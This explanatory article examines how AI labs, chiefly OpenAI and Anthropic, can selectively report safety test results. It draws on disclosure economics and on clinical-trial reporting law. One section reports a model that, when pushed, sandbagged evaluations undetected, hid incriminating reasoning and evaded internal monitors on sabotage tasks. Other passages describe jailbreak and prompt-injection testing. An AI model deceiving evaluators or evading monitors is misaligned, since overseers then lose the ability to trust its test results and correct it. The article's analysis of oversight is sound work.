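# Selective reporting on AI labs' continuously updated safety results pages

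## Safety results pages and what their publishers control

A safety results page, also called a dashboard or hub, is a web page where an AI laboratory publishes the results of safety tests on its own models and which it revises as the models change. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, opened one in May 2025, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs another. Readers can look up how often a model helps with dangerous requests or makes up facts. The laboratory picks the tests, runs most of them, writes the page and can change it at any time.

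That arrangement allows selective reporting, which means knowing what the results show and publishing only some of them without disclosing the selection. Medical researchers have studied the same problem for two decades in clinical trials, where drug companies test their own products. A laboratory could leave a bad result off its page, replace a test with one that gives better scores, or publish a result after the people who needed it have made their decisions. How much selective reporting is possible depends on how a safety score is produced, because each score involves many decisions.

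### How a test becomes a number

An evaluation is a test of a model, made up of prompts or tasks, a way of running them and a way of scoring the answers. The number it produces is the metric. The grader, which scores the answers, is usually another AI model because each release requires scoring more answers than people could read.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes a typical test for disallowed content, meaning material that a company's own rules forbid its model to produce. (A system card is the document a laboratory publishes about one model, usually at launch, with its safety tests and safeguards.) OpenAI assembled conversations that resemble difficult ones from real use, and built the set around cases that its existing models had not handled well. The metric, not_unsafe, is the share of a model's replies that do not break OpenAI's policy. On gore, GPT-5.5 Instant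 scored 0.703, compared with 0.867 for its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant. The new model therefore failed on about 30% of these hard conversations, which is only weak evidence of how often it fails in ordinary use.

OpenAI marked that fall as statistically significant using McNemar's test, which uses only the conversations where one model passed and the other failed to check whether the split is more uneven than chance would explain. A drop on hateful content, from 0.904 to 0.827, was not significant, so the set of conversations on that subject is probably not large.

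A model could get a perfect not_unsafe score by refusing everything, so OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* paired it with a second metric, not_overrefuse, which measures whether the model complies with harmless requests. A model could get a perfect score on that metric by complying with everything. Some of the harmless requests came from a public set of questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

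Jailbreak tests differ because they include an attacker, who uses prompts designed to get a model past its training to refuse. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an automated attacker talks to the model over several turns and changes tactics based on its answers. The grader scores each answer by how much it would help someone do harm. OpenAI gives the attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

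The reported success rate depends heavily on n, the number of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the model's success rate would be 0.99 to the power n, which is 99 percent against one attempt, about 90 percent against ten and about 37 percent against a hundred. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, but a publisher could still truthfully report very different figures for the same model by choosing a different n. OpenAI published a curve over n, which is the better practice. Grader errors also matter more as n grows. OpenAI noted of an earlier version of the test that, with many attempts, both the model and the grader have to be right every time, so a single false alarm can count as a failure of the model.

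Graders often come from the same laboratory as the model they grade. In the Model Report of October 2, 2026 on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes a test of political even-handedness in which one Claude model grades another on 1,350 pairs of requests. Anthropic also discloses that on ExploitGym, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, the model under test judges whether its own attack used the intended flaw.

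Tests can also become saturated, meaning that recent models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores of 0.649, 0.971, 0.998 and 1.000 for four successive OpenAI models on a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while it works. A laboratory has a legitimate reason to retire such a test, but it also decides when a test has reached that point. In September 2026 OpenAI retired this test as saturated along with a companion test, on which GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model in July, had scored 0.910.

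### The pages themselves

OpenAI launched its Safety Evaluations Hub on May 14, 2025. System cards described a model at launch, and the hub was meant to provide results after that. Wiggers (2025) reported in *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* that the company would share metrics on an "ongoing basis" and update the hub with "major model updates". In *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), OpenAI promised periodic updates but did not name an interval. Visitors could compare OpenAI's models on a chosen test.

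The hub had four families of tests, all on text:

- Disallowed content, with a standard set of prompts and a harder one, scored by an automated grader on not_unsafe and not_overrefuse.
- Jailbreaks, with prompts collected from human attackers and an academic benchmark called StrongReject. For each harmful request, the StrongReject score counted only the most effective tenth of the jailbreak techniques.
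- Hallucinations, meaning factual errors, with four thousand short questions from a set called SimpleQA and a second set of questions about people. The models could not browse the web, and OpenAI expected that browsing would have improved some of the results.
- Instruction hierarchy, which measured whether a model follows the system message (standing instructions that frame a conversation) over the developer's message, and the developer's over the user's.

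OpenAI stated on the hub that the hub showed a subset of the company's safety tests and was a snapshot to read alongside the system cards. This counts in OpenAI's favor, since selective reporting as defined above requires silence about the selection. But OpenAI did not say how many tests it had left out or how it had chosen the rest, so readers could not tell whether the subset was representative or flattering.

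In October 2025, OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) still listed the hub alongside system cards among the company's transparency measures. By June 2026 the company's main safety page linked to a "deployment safety hub", according to ConductAtlas (2026), an outside service that tracks changes to company web pages. The stated purpose of OpenAI's *Deployment safety* is to share the company's technical safety work, including "how deployed models perform in evaluations". Unlike the 2025 hub, it is a list of system cards and addenda, with one entry per model or update, and each card has its own tests and comparison tables. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, has a change log section and a downloadable copy.

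The new site has far more material than the old hub, but following one test across many models is harder because readers have to collect the scores from separate cards, and OpenAI warns that scores from older cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones.

On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic publishes what it calls "select safety evaluation summaries" for each model and refers readers to the system card for its complete publicly reported results. The topics vary by model. In the October 2026 report, the entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 covers political even-handedness and honesty, the Haiku 5.5 entry covers elections and the safety of agents (models that take actions on a computer), and the Opus 5.5 entry covers disordered eating and attempts to get out of a closed test environment. Most entries also summarize tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Readers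 who want to compare how all three models handle questions about disordered eating need to open the system cards.

The selection includes some unfavorable results. Anthropic reports there that Sonnet 5.5 stuck to what it believed under pressure less often than the older Sonnet 5. It also reports that Opus 5.5 gave a slightly lower share of harmless answers on disordered eating than Opus 5 (95.64 against 96.89 percent) when developers accessed it directly. On another page of the hub, Anthropic (2026) commits to a system card or addendum with each new model family, and to Risk Reports every three to six months. Independent outside parties may review the Risk Reports.

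Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta have published model cards, which are similar to system cards. It is less clear whether any of them also keeps a continuously updated page of safety scores, and conclusions about OpenAI and Anthropic may not apply to them.

### Pages, cards, leaderboards and registries

A safety results page is easy to confuse with other places where test results appear. The useful difference is in who holds which powers.

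| | Who chooses the tests | Who runs them | Who publishes | Who can delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety results page | The laboratory | Mostly the laboratory | The laboratory | The laboratory |
| System card | The laboratory | Mostly the laboratory, with some outside testers | The laboratory | The laboratory, though downloaded copies survive |
| Third-party leaderboard | The leaderboard's operator | Usually the operator | The operator | The operator |
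| Trial registry | The trial's sponsor, in a plan lodged around the start | The sponsor, or researchers working for it | The registry, from what the sponsor submits | Nobody quietly, since earlier versions stay public |

An AI lab controls every stage of both its system cards and its safety results page. A system card covers one launch, while a results page is updated over time and encourages readers to compare models. This distinction is less clear on OpenAI's current site, because its system cards are also web pages that the company revises.

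The UK government's AI Security Institute, a US government center and the security company Gray Swan helped create a prompt injection test that appears on Anthropic's hub. Anthropic still decided to feature the test's result for Haiku 5.5, which showed an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts falling to 7.1 percent, from 83.2 percent for the previous Haiku. A leaderboard takes such decisions away from the laboratory, although its operator may depend on the laboratory for access to a model before release. With a trial registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government runs, the sponsor still designs and conducts the trial and loses only the ability to change the record without others seeing.

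### The choices behind a published score

The publisher of a safety results page decides which tests to show, which version of the model to test, how much reasoning to allow it, whether to leave the product's safeguards on, which older model to compare it with, when to publish and what to remove. A lab can have good reasons for each decision, but most of these decisions can change the published figure.

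A model's name may not identify which version a laboratory tested. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card dated August 6, that "GPT-5.6 Sol" now referred to two versions, a new one in ChatGPT and the July one in its coding and work products. A laboratory can also test only one model in a family. The July card covered three models, but OpenAI ran its most realistic test only on Sol, not on the two cheaper models. In that test, OpenAI had the new model write a new last reply for past ChatGPT conversations, then estimated how often the product would break the rules in real use. The forecast for forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies.

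Reasoning effort is the amount of thinking a model does before it answers, and many products let the user set it. OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest setting, because most use happens at that setting, and ran the tests of dangerous capabilities at the highest, to find the upper limit of those capabilities. Both reasons are sound, but the same release gave paying customers a slider to increase the effort, and the safety scores do not cover the higher settings.

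Safeguards are the filters and standing instructions that a company puts around a model in its products. OpenAI generally runs its content and jailbreak tests without them, which makes the product look less safe than it is, but it left the protections for minors on when testing behavior toward users under 18. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with the outer biological filters off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. Variants with full safeguards refused every time. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even with the filters off. An accurate table could therefore have shown the model refusing almost none of these requests or all of them, depending on the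 version and the setting.

Standing instructions have a similar but milder effect. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged opposing political views in 41.4 percent of cases when developers accessed it directly and in 60.2 percent on Anthropic's website, where it has instructions to be even-handed.

A publisher's choice of comparison model can make a decline look like an improvement. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.765 on gore. OpenAI compared it with the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, which had scored 0.827, and reported that Sol did worse. Sol would have looked much safer compared with the original GPT-5.5 Instant, which had scored 0.604 in the same table. OpenAI used the model it was about to replace, which was the natural choice and the less flattering one, but no outside rule required it to.

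A reader can't easily make the comparison from older documents either. The original GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.827 on hateful content in the May card and 1.000 in the August card. The August table lists that model's May and June updates separately, so the test probably changed, not the model. Sol's score of 0.982 is much higher than the first figure but slightly lower than the second.

The laboratory also chooses when to publish results, within whatever the law requires. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on July 9 and added results from an automated attacker on August 3. A laboratory can remove results just as easily. On September 9, six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI removed a chart comparing how often models reason about their graders, "to reduce confusion", and recorded the removal in the card's change log.

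## Does control by the lab invite selective reporting?

A laboratory that tests its own models and owns the page where the scores appear has a conflict of interest. The case for expecting selective reporting builds on that conflict in four steps:

1. The laboratory gains when its models score well.
2. It chooses which results to publish.
3. Readers can't see what it left out.
4. Therefore it will leave out bad results.

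The first three statements are mostly true. The fourth doesn't follow from them, because hiding a bad result helps a lab only if readers think better of a silent lab than of one that published the bad result. Since 1981, economists have studied when that happens.

### Testing the premises

Good safety scores help a laboratory with customers, regulators and investors. Investors matter a lot to OpenAI at the moment. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the company was changing its top executives in August ahead of a planned sale of shares to the public. Bad scores can cost a laboratory money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported that OpenAI had just shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests.

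Some alarming results are good for business, though. OpenAI wrote at the top of the safety overview in its GPT-6 Astra card that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's own scale. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards as a result, but it was also telling customers that the model is very good at security work. A lab gets no such benefit from announcing that its model gives worse answers to people who talk about suicide. Labs probably have the strongest incentive to withhold results of that kind, unless the law penalizes them for doing so.

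The laboratory chooses what appears on its page, but its staff may disagree about what to publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. He also described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. This is one former employee's account from more than two years ago, and it concerns research, so it is only weak evidence about tables of test scores. The laboratory's control is also limited, because outside testers such as SecureBio publish their own reports and employees who leave can talk to reporters.

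Readers can sometimes see that a result is missing. OpenAI's August 2026 card for GPT-5.6 covers two models, Sol and the smaller Luna. OpenAI wrote that both matched earlier models at resisting prompt injection, but the table of scores has no column for Luna. The omission is probably harmless, since every model in the table scored at least 0.998. Readers can notice it only because the card's tables on forbidden content, images and mental health all include Luna. They could not have noticed if OpenAI had run a test on both models and published nothing about it.

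### Why silence might not pay

The best argument against expecting selective reporting comes from two papers written independently, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Both consider a seller who knows how good a product is and can either prove it to buyers or say nothing, but cannot lie. Both conclude that the seller will end up disclosing the quality, even if no law requires it.

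Suppose safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and everyone knows each lab has tested its model. If readers assumed that a silent lab had an average score of 0.5, every lab with a higher score would publish it. Readers would then infer that the silent labs had all scored below 0.5 and lower their estimate to 0.25. Labs with scores between 0.25 and 0.5 would now do better by publishing, so readers would lower their estimate to 0.125, and so on. This process, which economists call unraveling, stops only when every lab has published except the one with the worst possible score, which gains nothing by publishing.

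A laboratory's control over its safety results page would do little harm if readers treated any gap as the worst possible news, because the laboratory would then fill the gap to avoid that conclusion. This works only if publishing puts little burden on the laboratory and readers can trust the published number, draw the right conclusion from a gap, and know that the laboratory has a result to publish. Readers of safety results pages often don't know whether there is an unpublished result.

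### When readers don't know whether a test exists

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), the accounting researcher Ronald Dye modeled a market in which investors don't know whether a company's managers have received a piece of information. In this model, managers who have bad news can stay silent and pass for managers who have no news.

In the same example, scores are still spread evenly between 0 and 1, but now the laboratory has run the test only with probability p, and it can't prove that it has no result. If readers assume a score of t when the laboratory is silent, it will publish a result above t and withhold one below t.

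Readers who see silence face two possibilities. With probability 1 − p the laboratory has no result, and their best guess is the average score, 1/2. With probability p × t it has a result below t, and their best guess is t/2. Their overall estimate is the average of those two guesses, weighted by how likely each case is:

t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out gives the equation for the threshold:

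(p/2)t² + (1 − p)t − (1 − p)/2 = 0

The solution is t = s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − p. s is also the probability that the laboratory stays silent.

| Chance that the laboratory has a result (p) | Threshold below which it withholds (t) | Chance that it is silent | Chance that a silent laboratory is hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
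| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | – |

When readers are certain that a result exists (p = 1), the laboratory publishes everything, as Grossman and Milgrom predicted. When p is 0.5, it hides the worst 41 percent of its results. That share falls slowly as p rises, and even when p is 0.99, the laboratory can still profitably hide the worst 9 percent.

Readers in this model judge silent laboratories correctly on average, because they allow for the chance that a silent laboratory is hiding a bad score. But they can't tell which ones are hiding a score and which never ran the test. At p = 0.9, readers assume a score of 0.24 for every silent laboratory, whether it is hiding a score of 0.05 or never ran the test, in which case the fair guess would be 0.5. Readers lose information only about the worst scores, which matter most for safety.

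On a real page, p differs from test to test. Readers knew about the two prompt injection tests that OpenAI retired in September, because earlier cards had included them. Removing them silently would have looked suspicious, and OpenAI gave its reason. Readers don't expect results from a test that a lab has only used internally, or from a familiar test run on an early version of an AI model or at an unusual setting. Under the theoretical model, omission should therefore be rare among well-known tests and more common among tests unknown outside the lab. A lab could raise p by announcing its tests before running them, which is the purpose of preregistration.

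Dye's model also assumes that chance determines whether a result exists, but a laboratory decides which tests to run. If it expects a bad score, it can skip the test and truthfully say that it has no result. That wouldn't count as selective reporting, since there would be nothing to report, but readers would know no more than if the laboratory had hidden the score.

### How people respond to silence

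Real readers may also be less suspicious than the theory assumes. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in laboratory experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

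Senders revealed high numbers but often withheld low ones, though they should have revealed every number except perhaps the 1. Receivers guessed too high when a number was withheld, so senders benefited from withholding. Senders' stated beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and those who expected higher guesses withheld more.

Receivers in this experiment always knew that the sender had a number, which corresponds to p = 1 in the example above, so their mistake adds to the problem Dye described. Even a small share of credulous readers can give a laboratory reason to hide results. If p is 1 and a fifth of readers treat silence as an average score while the rest reason perfectly, a laboratory that cares about the average opinion of its readers will hide the worst sixth of its results.

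Receivers became more skeptical when the experimenters told them the true number after each round. Readers of a safety results page almost never learn what an omitted score was. However, those readers include regulators, journalists and rival laboratories, who know more about the subject and have more reason to be suspicious than participants in a short game for small sums. The experiment is good evidence that people can underreact to withheld information even in a very simple setting, but it can't show how much a laboratory gains by leaving out a score.

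### Bad news that OpenAI has published

If OpenAI withheld everything unfavorable, two of its 2026 disclosures would be hard to explain.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the web version of the August card, reports a "statistically significant regression" for GPT-5.6 Sol in long conversations about self-harm. In the test, a simulated user tried to draw out bad answers from each model and adapted to what the model wrote. The metric was again not_unsafe, but OpenAI applied it to all of the model's messages instead of only the last one. Sol scored 0.901, compared with 0.967 for the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it was replacing, so the share of messages that broke the rules tripled from 3.3 to 9.9 percent. Luna scored 0.911.

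OpenAI added that it "did not observe an increase in undesirable responses" on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance in trials with live users. It promised to keep monitoring after launch and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

Both findings could be right, since the simulated conversations were deliberately hard. Sol also scored about the same as its predecessor on a simpler self-harm test, 0.934 against 0.937. But OpenAI published a score for the bad result and no figures for the reassuring one, so readers can't judge whether the online trial was large enough to find a problem. Suppose bad answers about self-harm rose from 1 to 3 in every 100,000 conversations. A trial with 50,000 conversations on each model would produce, on average, 0.5 bad answers from the old model and 1.5 from the new one, a difference that would be easy to miss.

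In the August card, OpenAI's explanation again softened an unfavorable result. The company asked readers to treat its jailbreak results, "including regressions when compared to previous models", as directional rather than definitive, because it was still revising the test. In September, when GPT-6 Astra improved on a similar test, OpenAI called the improvement "promising evidence" that its training worked against unfamiliar attacks and did not repeat the warning alongside that result. It had good reason for more confidence, because the attackers were quite different from those used in Astra's training. Still, a lab that publishes every number can create a favorable impression by attaching more caveats to the bad ones.

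The other major disclosure concerns monitorability, which is how well overseers can detect a model's misbehavior, here mostly by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. Of the seven main safety points that OpenAI listed at the start of the GPT-6 Astra card, five described improvements or new protections, one was the cybersecurity finding, and one was that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

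OpenAI qualified this result too. The findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI had also found no sign that the model was hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. These qualifications are reasonable, but the disclosure still reflected badly on OpenAI. In the same list, OpenAI presented broad monitoring as an extra protection for Astra's users, so it was admitting a weakness in one of its own safeguards. A model that can deliberately underperform without being detected also casts some doubt on the company's other test results.

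These disclosures rule out the crude argument that the laboratory publishes only good news. They can't show how much bad news OpenAI kept back, because nobody outside the company knows how many unfavorable results it had. They also concern subjects on which readers might have noticed silence. OpenAI has called preserving its ability to monitor models' reasoning a core research goal, and many people would expect a company with a very popular chatbot to report on self-harm. Dye's model predicts disclosure in such cases, so these disclosures reveal little about how OpenAI reports tests that outsiders don't know to ask about.

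### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson was better placed than most people to know what OpenAI left out of its safety reports. He wrote the reports for 12 launches during three and a half years at the company, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) identifies him as the former head of transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. He announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, 2026.

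Robinson's complaint was about speed and care. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", and that this approach becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more capable. As an example, he cited an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup so that one human mistake can't cause a disaster.

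Constantin summarized the reply that an OpenAI spokesperson gave to Bloomberg. The company said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

Neither Constantin nor The News International reports Robinson accusing OpenAI of hiding, changing or delaying test results. His most relevant remark on reporting comes from a Business Insider interview, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 retold in *原OpenAI安全负责人戴维·罗宾逊“炮轰”老东家* (2026). He was troubled that OpenAI kept publishing warnings and then trained and deployed the models it had warned about.

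That criticism assumes OpenAI does publish bad news. If the criticism is right, the company may be willing to do so because a warning that doesn't stop a launch does it less harm. OpenAI would then have less incentive to hide bad results than the argument at the start of this section assumes, at least for general warnings. A low score on a specific test may be more damaging, because competitors can quote it.

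Robinson did not accuse OpenAI of withholding results, which is weak evidence that it did not routinely do so. His essay was about a different problem, and his job limited what he could see. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes his team as a link between the people who built the models and the public, and notes that he was neither a programmer nor a data scientist. If researchers never passed on a result, his team might not have known it existed.

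### Selection without intent

Someone must know what the results show to report them selectively, but they don't have to intend to mislead. Ordinary, well-meant decisions can mislead readers too.

A team can report selectively without meaning to if it rechecks only disappointing results. Suppose a model's true score on a test is 90 percent, chance typically moves a single run by about 2 points in either direction, and the team expects 90 because the previous model scored 90. If a run comes in below 90, the team suspects a bug, reruns the test and publishes the second score. If a run comes in above 90, the team publishes it immediately. The published score will average about 90.8, even though every number comes from a real run and the team believes it is being careful. The team could remove the bias by repeating every test or by publishing both runs.

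The way a laboratory builds its tests can also favor its newest model. For one set of jailbreak tests in the Astra card, OpenAI used prompts from automated attackers that it had instructed to get past earlier GPT models. The older models did worse on these prompts, as OpenAI told readers to expect. In an extreme case, two equally safe models would each fail on a random 10 percent of prompts, but the test would include only prompts that the older model had failed. The older model would then score 0 and the newer one about 90 percent. OpenAI's test was less extreme, and the company disclosed how it had made the prompts, but a reader who looked only at the scores would overestimate the improvement.

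Deadlines probably contribute to selective reporting as well. A bad result is harder to publish than a good one because it needs an explanation, a second check and perhaps a fix. Robinson described OpenAI as a company that "sprints from one launch to the next". A team under that pressure could leave an awkward result for a later update and then never return to it. Staff turnover makes this more likely, since the people who remember an unfinished test may leave. Axios reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams there, had both left by mid-August.

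Whether a lab meant to hide results matters when deciding whether to punish it, but outsiders can rarely prove intent. They can detect missing results much more easily if they have a list of the tests the lab ran to compare with what it published. This comparison would also catch results left out through disorganization, which may be a large share of the missing ones. In clinical trials, where researchers can make this comparison, drug companies have often had a better record of reporting results than universities, despite having more money at stake.

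## Missing and late results

A result is omitted if a laboratory obtained it but never publishes it. A result is late if the laboratory publishes it after readers needed it or after a rule required it. Until a late result appears, readers can't tell from the page whether it is late or omitted.

On April 15, 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 both lacked a safety document, and readers could not tell from the companies' pages which gap was temporary. Google had released its model in late March and repeatedly said that a report was coming. It published a short model card later that week. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 on April 14 and did not plan to publish a system card for it.

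With a deadline, readers can tell when a missing result is overdue without guessing the publisher's intentions. Setting one requires deciding which results must be reported and when the time allowed for reporting them begins. US law specifies both for clinical trials, but nobody has specified them for safety results pages.

### Missing models, tests and variants

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, tabulated what seven AI companies had reported about the dangerous capabilities of their main models. It looked for tests in four areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, and scheming, which means deceiving or working against the people in charge. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had reported something in all four.

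The institute found no relevant model card for xAI's Grok 3. A missing model is the easiest gap to find because companies have to name the models they sell, so anyone can compare the list of products with the list of cards.

In its model card for Llama 4 Maverick, Meta wrote that it had tested whether the model could help with weapons and cyberattacks, but it gave no scores, so readers knew it had withheld results. Readers couldn't tell whether Meta had run any tests on AI research or scheming, because it reported nothing on either.

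A company can also leave a variant out of otherwise good documentation for a model family. OpenAI sold GPT-5 in six versions, wrote its system card mainly about two of them and put evaluations of other versions in an appendix, which is a sensible way to handle a large family. Without such an appendix, a reader who looks up the family will still find a card and may assume that it covers every version. That assumption could be wrong, because variants with extra training for a particular job, such as coding, can behave quite differently from the model they came from.

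### The deadline for clinical trials

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) requires the sponsor of a covered trial, usually the company or university that started it, to register the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The sponsor must then submit results to the site within a year of the primary completion date, which is the day of the last participant's final visit for measuring the trial's main outcome.

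The law covers trials in which researchers assign people a drug, biological product or medical device regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It excludes observational studies, phase 1 trials (the earliest tests of a drug in people) and small feasibility studies of devices. Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, found that the law covered under 15 percent of the registered studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023.

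For ten years people disagreed about which trials the law covered, so nobody outside the government could measure compliance well. The government's Final Rule, in force since January 18, 2017, tied coverage to particular fields in the registry. The first results under the rule came due in January 2018. Sponsors can still get more time in some cases, mainly when the FDA has not yet approved the product or the use they are testing.

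If a sponsor never enters a trial's actual completion date, the deadline for reporting results still applies and runs from the date the sponsor had predicted, according to *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* by the Bennett Institute, an Oxford University group that tracks overdue trials. Sponsors must also report results for trials they stop early, unless they withdrew the trial before anyone enrolled.

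### How many sponsors meet it

In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre of the Oxford group checked the registry once the rule had been working for about 20 months. They started with all 316,342 trials on the site on September 16, 2019, and removed those the law did not cover, those whose results were not yet due, and 666 with official permission to delay. That left 4,209 trials with results due.

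| Status in September 2019 | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results submitted on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Results submitted late | 964 | 22.9% |
| No results submitted | 1,523 | 36.2% |

In all, 63.8 percent of the trials had results at some point. The median time from primary completion to submission was 424 days, 59 days over the limit. The share of trials with results submitted on time had not improved since July 2018.

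Some of the 1,523 trials without results had only just become overdue, and their sponsors may have reported soon afterwards. Others may have published in a journal, which doesn't satisfy the law and wasn't counted in the study. The researchers could use the deadline to identify overdue trials, but not to determine which sponsors would never report.

After adjusting for the type of trial and other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were 3.08 times as high for companies as for sponsors outside industry and the US government, such as universities. Experience seemed to matter even more: the odds were almost 12 times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. US government sponsors did worst, reporting 31.4 percent of their trials on time. Large sponsors can afford staff who know the system, and Califf and colleagues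 cite interviews in which people who work on trials named a central office with such experience as one key to compliance.

Submissions rose steeply as the due date approached, especially from companies. But overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported if a company had sponsored them. Perhaps companies report ordinary results routinely, so the ones they miss are more often results they would rather not publish. The overdue company trials may instead have been the ones with messy data or a defunct sponsor. The study can't show which explanation is right, because it recorded whether results were on the registry, not whether they were good or bad.

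AI labs resemble large drug companies more than universities. They have money, staff and frequent practice at writing system cards, so most could probably meet a deadline. An overdue result from a lab would therefore deserve more suspicion than one from a small university department.

### The position in 2026

In 2026, the FDA reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers of their obligations and announced that 29.6 percent of the studies highly likely to fall under the reporting duty had no results on the site. The estimate from the Bennett Institute's tracker is lower, at 21.5 percent, according to *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* by TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting.

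The two figures differ mainly because it is still hard to tell which trials the law covers. The FDA searched the registry for trials that would probably qualify. The Bennett Institute infers coverage from public fields, since ClinicalTrials.gov doesn't publish its own determination. The institute also waits an extra 30 days before calling a trial overdue and assumes that a certificate of delay extends the deadline by two years, which lowers its count. FDA staff may have to read confidential files to be certain whether the law covers a single trial.

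By the Oxford group's counts, the missing share fell from 36.2 percent in 2019 to 21.5 percent in 2026. Part of that fall reflects the extra time sponsors had to submit results. In 2019 the oldest trials under the rule were less than two years overdue, while by 2026 sponsors had had up to eight years to catch up. A count that includes late results tends to improve as trials age, even if sponsors are as late as ever. An outsider who checks a safety results page only once, long after the launches, will likewise fail to see which results came late.

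Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, said companies were suppressing unfavorable results "far too often". The 29.6 percent figure doesn't support that by itself, since it includes trials that were forgotten or abandoned and trials with favorable results. TranspariMED thinks deliberate concealment is less of a problem at universities, where writing up a failed treatment does little for a researcher's career. Researchers need to know what the missing results were to find out whether bad results go missing more often than good ones.

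### Did the law reduce hidden results?

A company seeking approval for a drug submits its trials to the FDA. The agency later publishes its reviews of approved drugs, which describe the trials, including some that never reached a journal. Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, used these reviews to study 37 drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2014. They found 142 industry-funded trials that tested whether the drugs worked, and searched the registry and the medical literature for each one.

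The study divided the trials by whether the FDA Amendments Act (FDAAA) applied to them, and used FDA reviewers' judgments to classify each result as positive or non-positive. Non-positive results include both negative and unclear ones.

| | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 101 | 41 |
| Registered | 64% | 100% |
| Results on the registry | 10% | 100% |
| Positive trials missing from journals | 0 of 72 | 0 of 35 |
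| Non-positive trials missing from journals | 10 of 29 | 0 of 6 |
| Non-positive trials published misleadingly | 7 of 29 | 1 of 6 |

Before the Act, companies published every success but hid or misdescribed 17 of 29 disappointing results. Afterwards they published every result, though one article was misleading.

The evidence on publication is weaker because there were only six non-positive trials after the Act. If each had still had the old 10 in 29 chance of staying unpublished, all six would have been published about 8 percent of the time. The change on the registry, from 10 to 100 percent, is much too large to be luck, but the Act may not be the only cause. Leading medical journals had started to require registration in 2005, and campaigners were pressing companies to publish.

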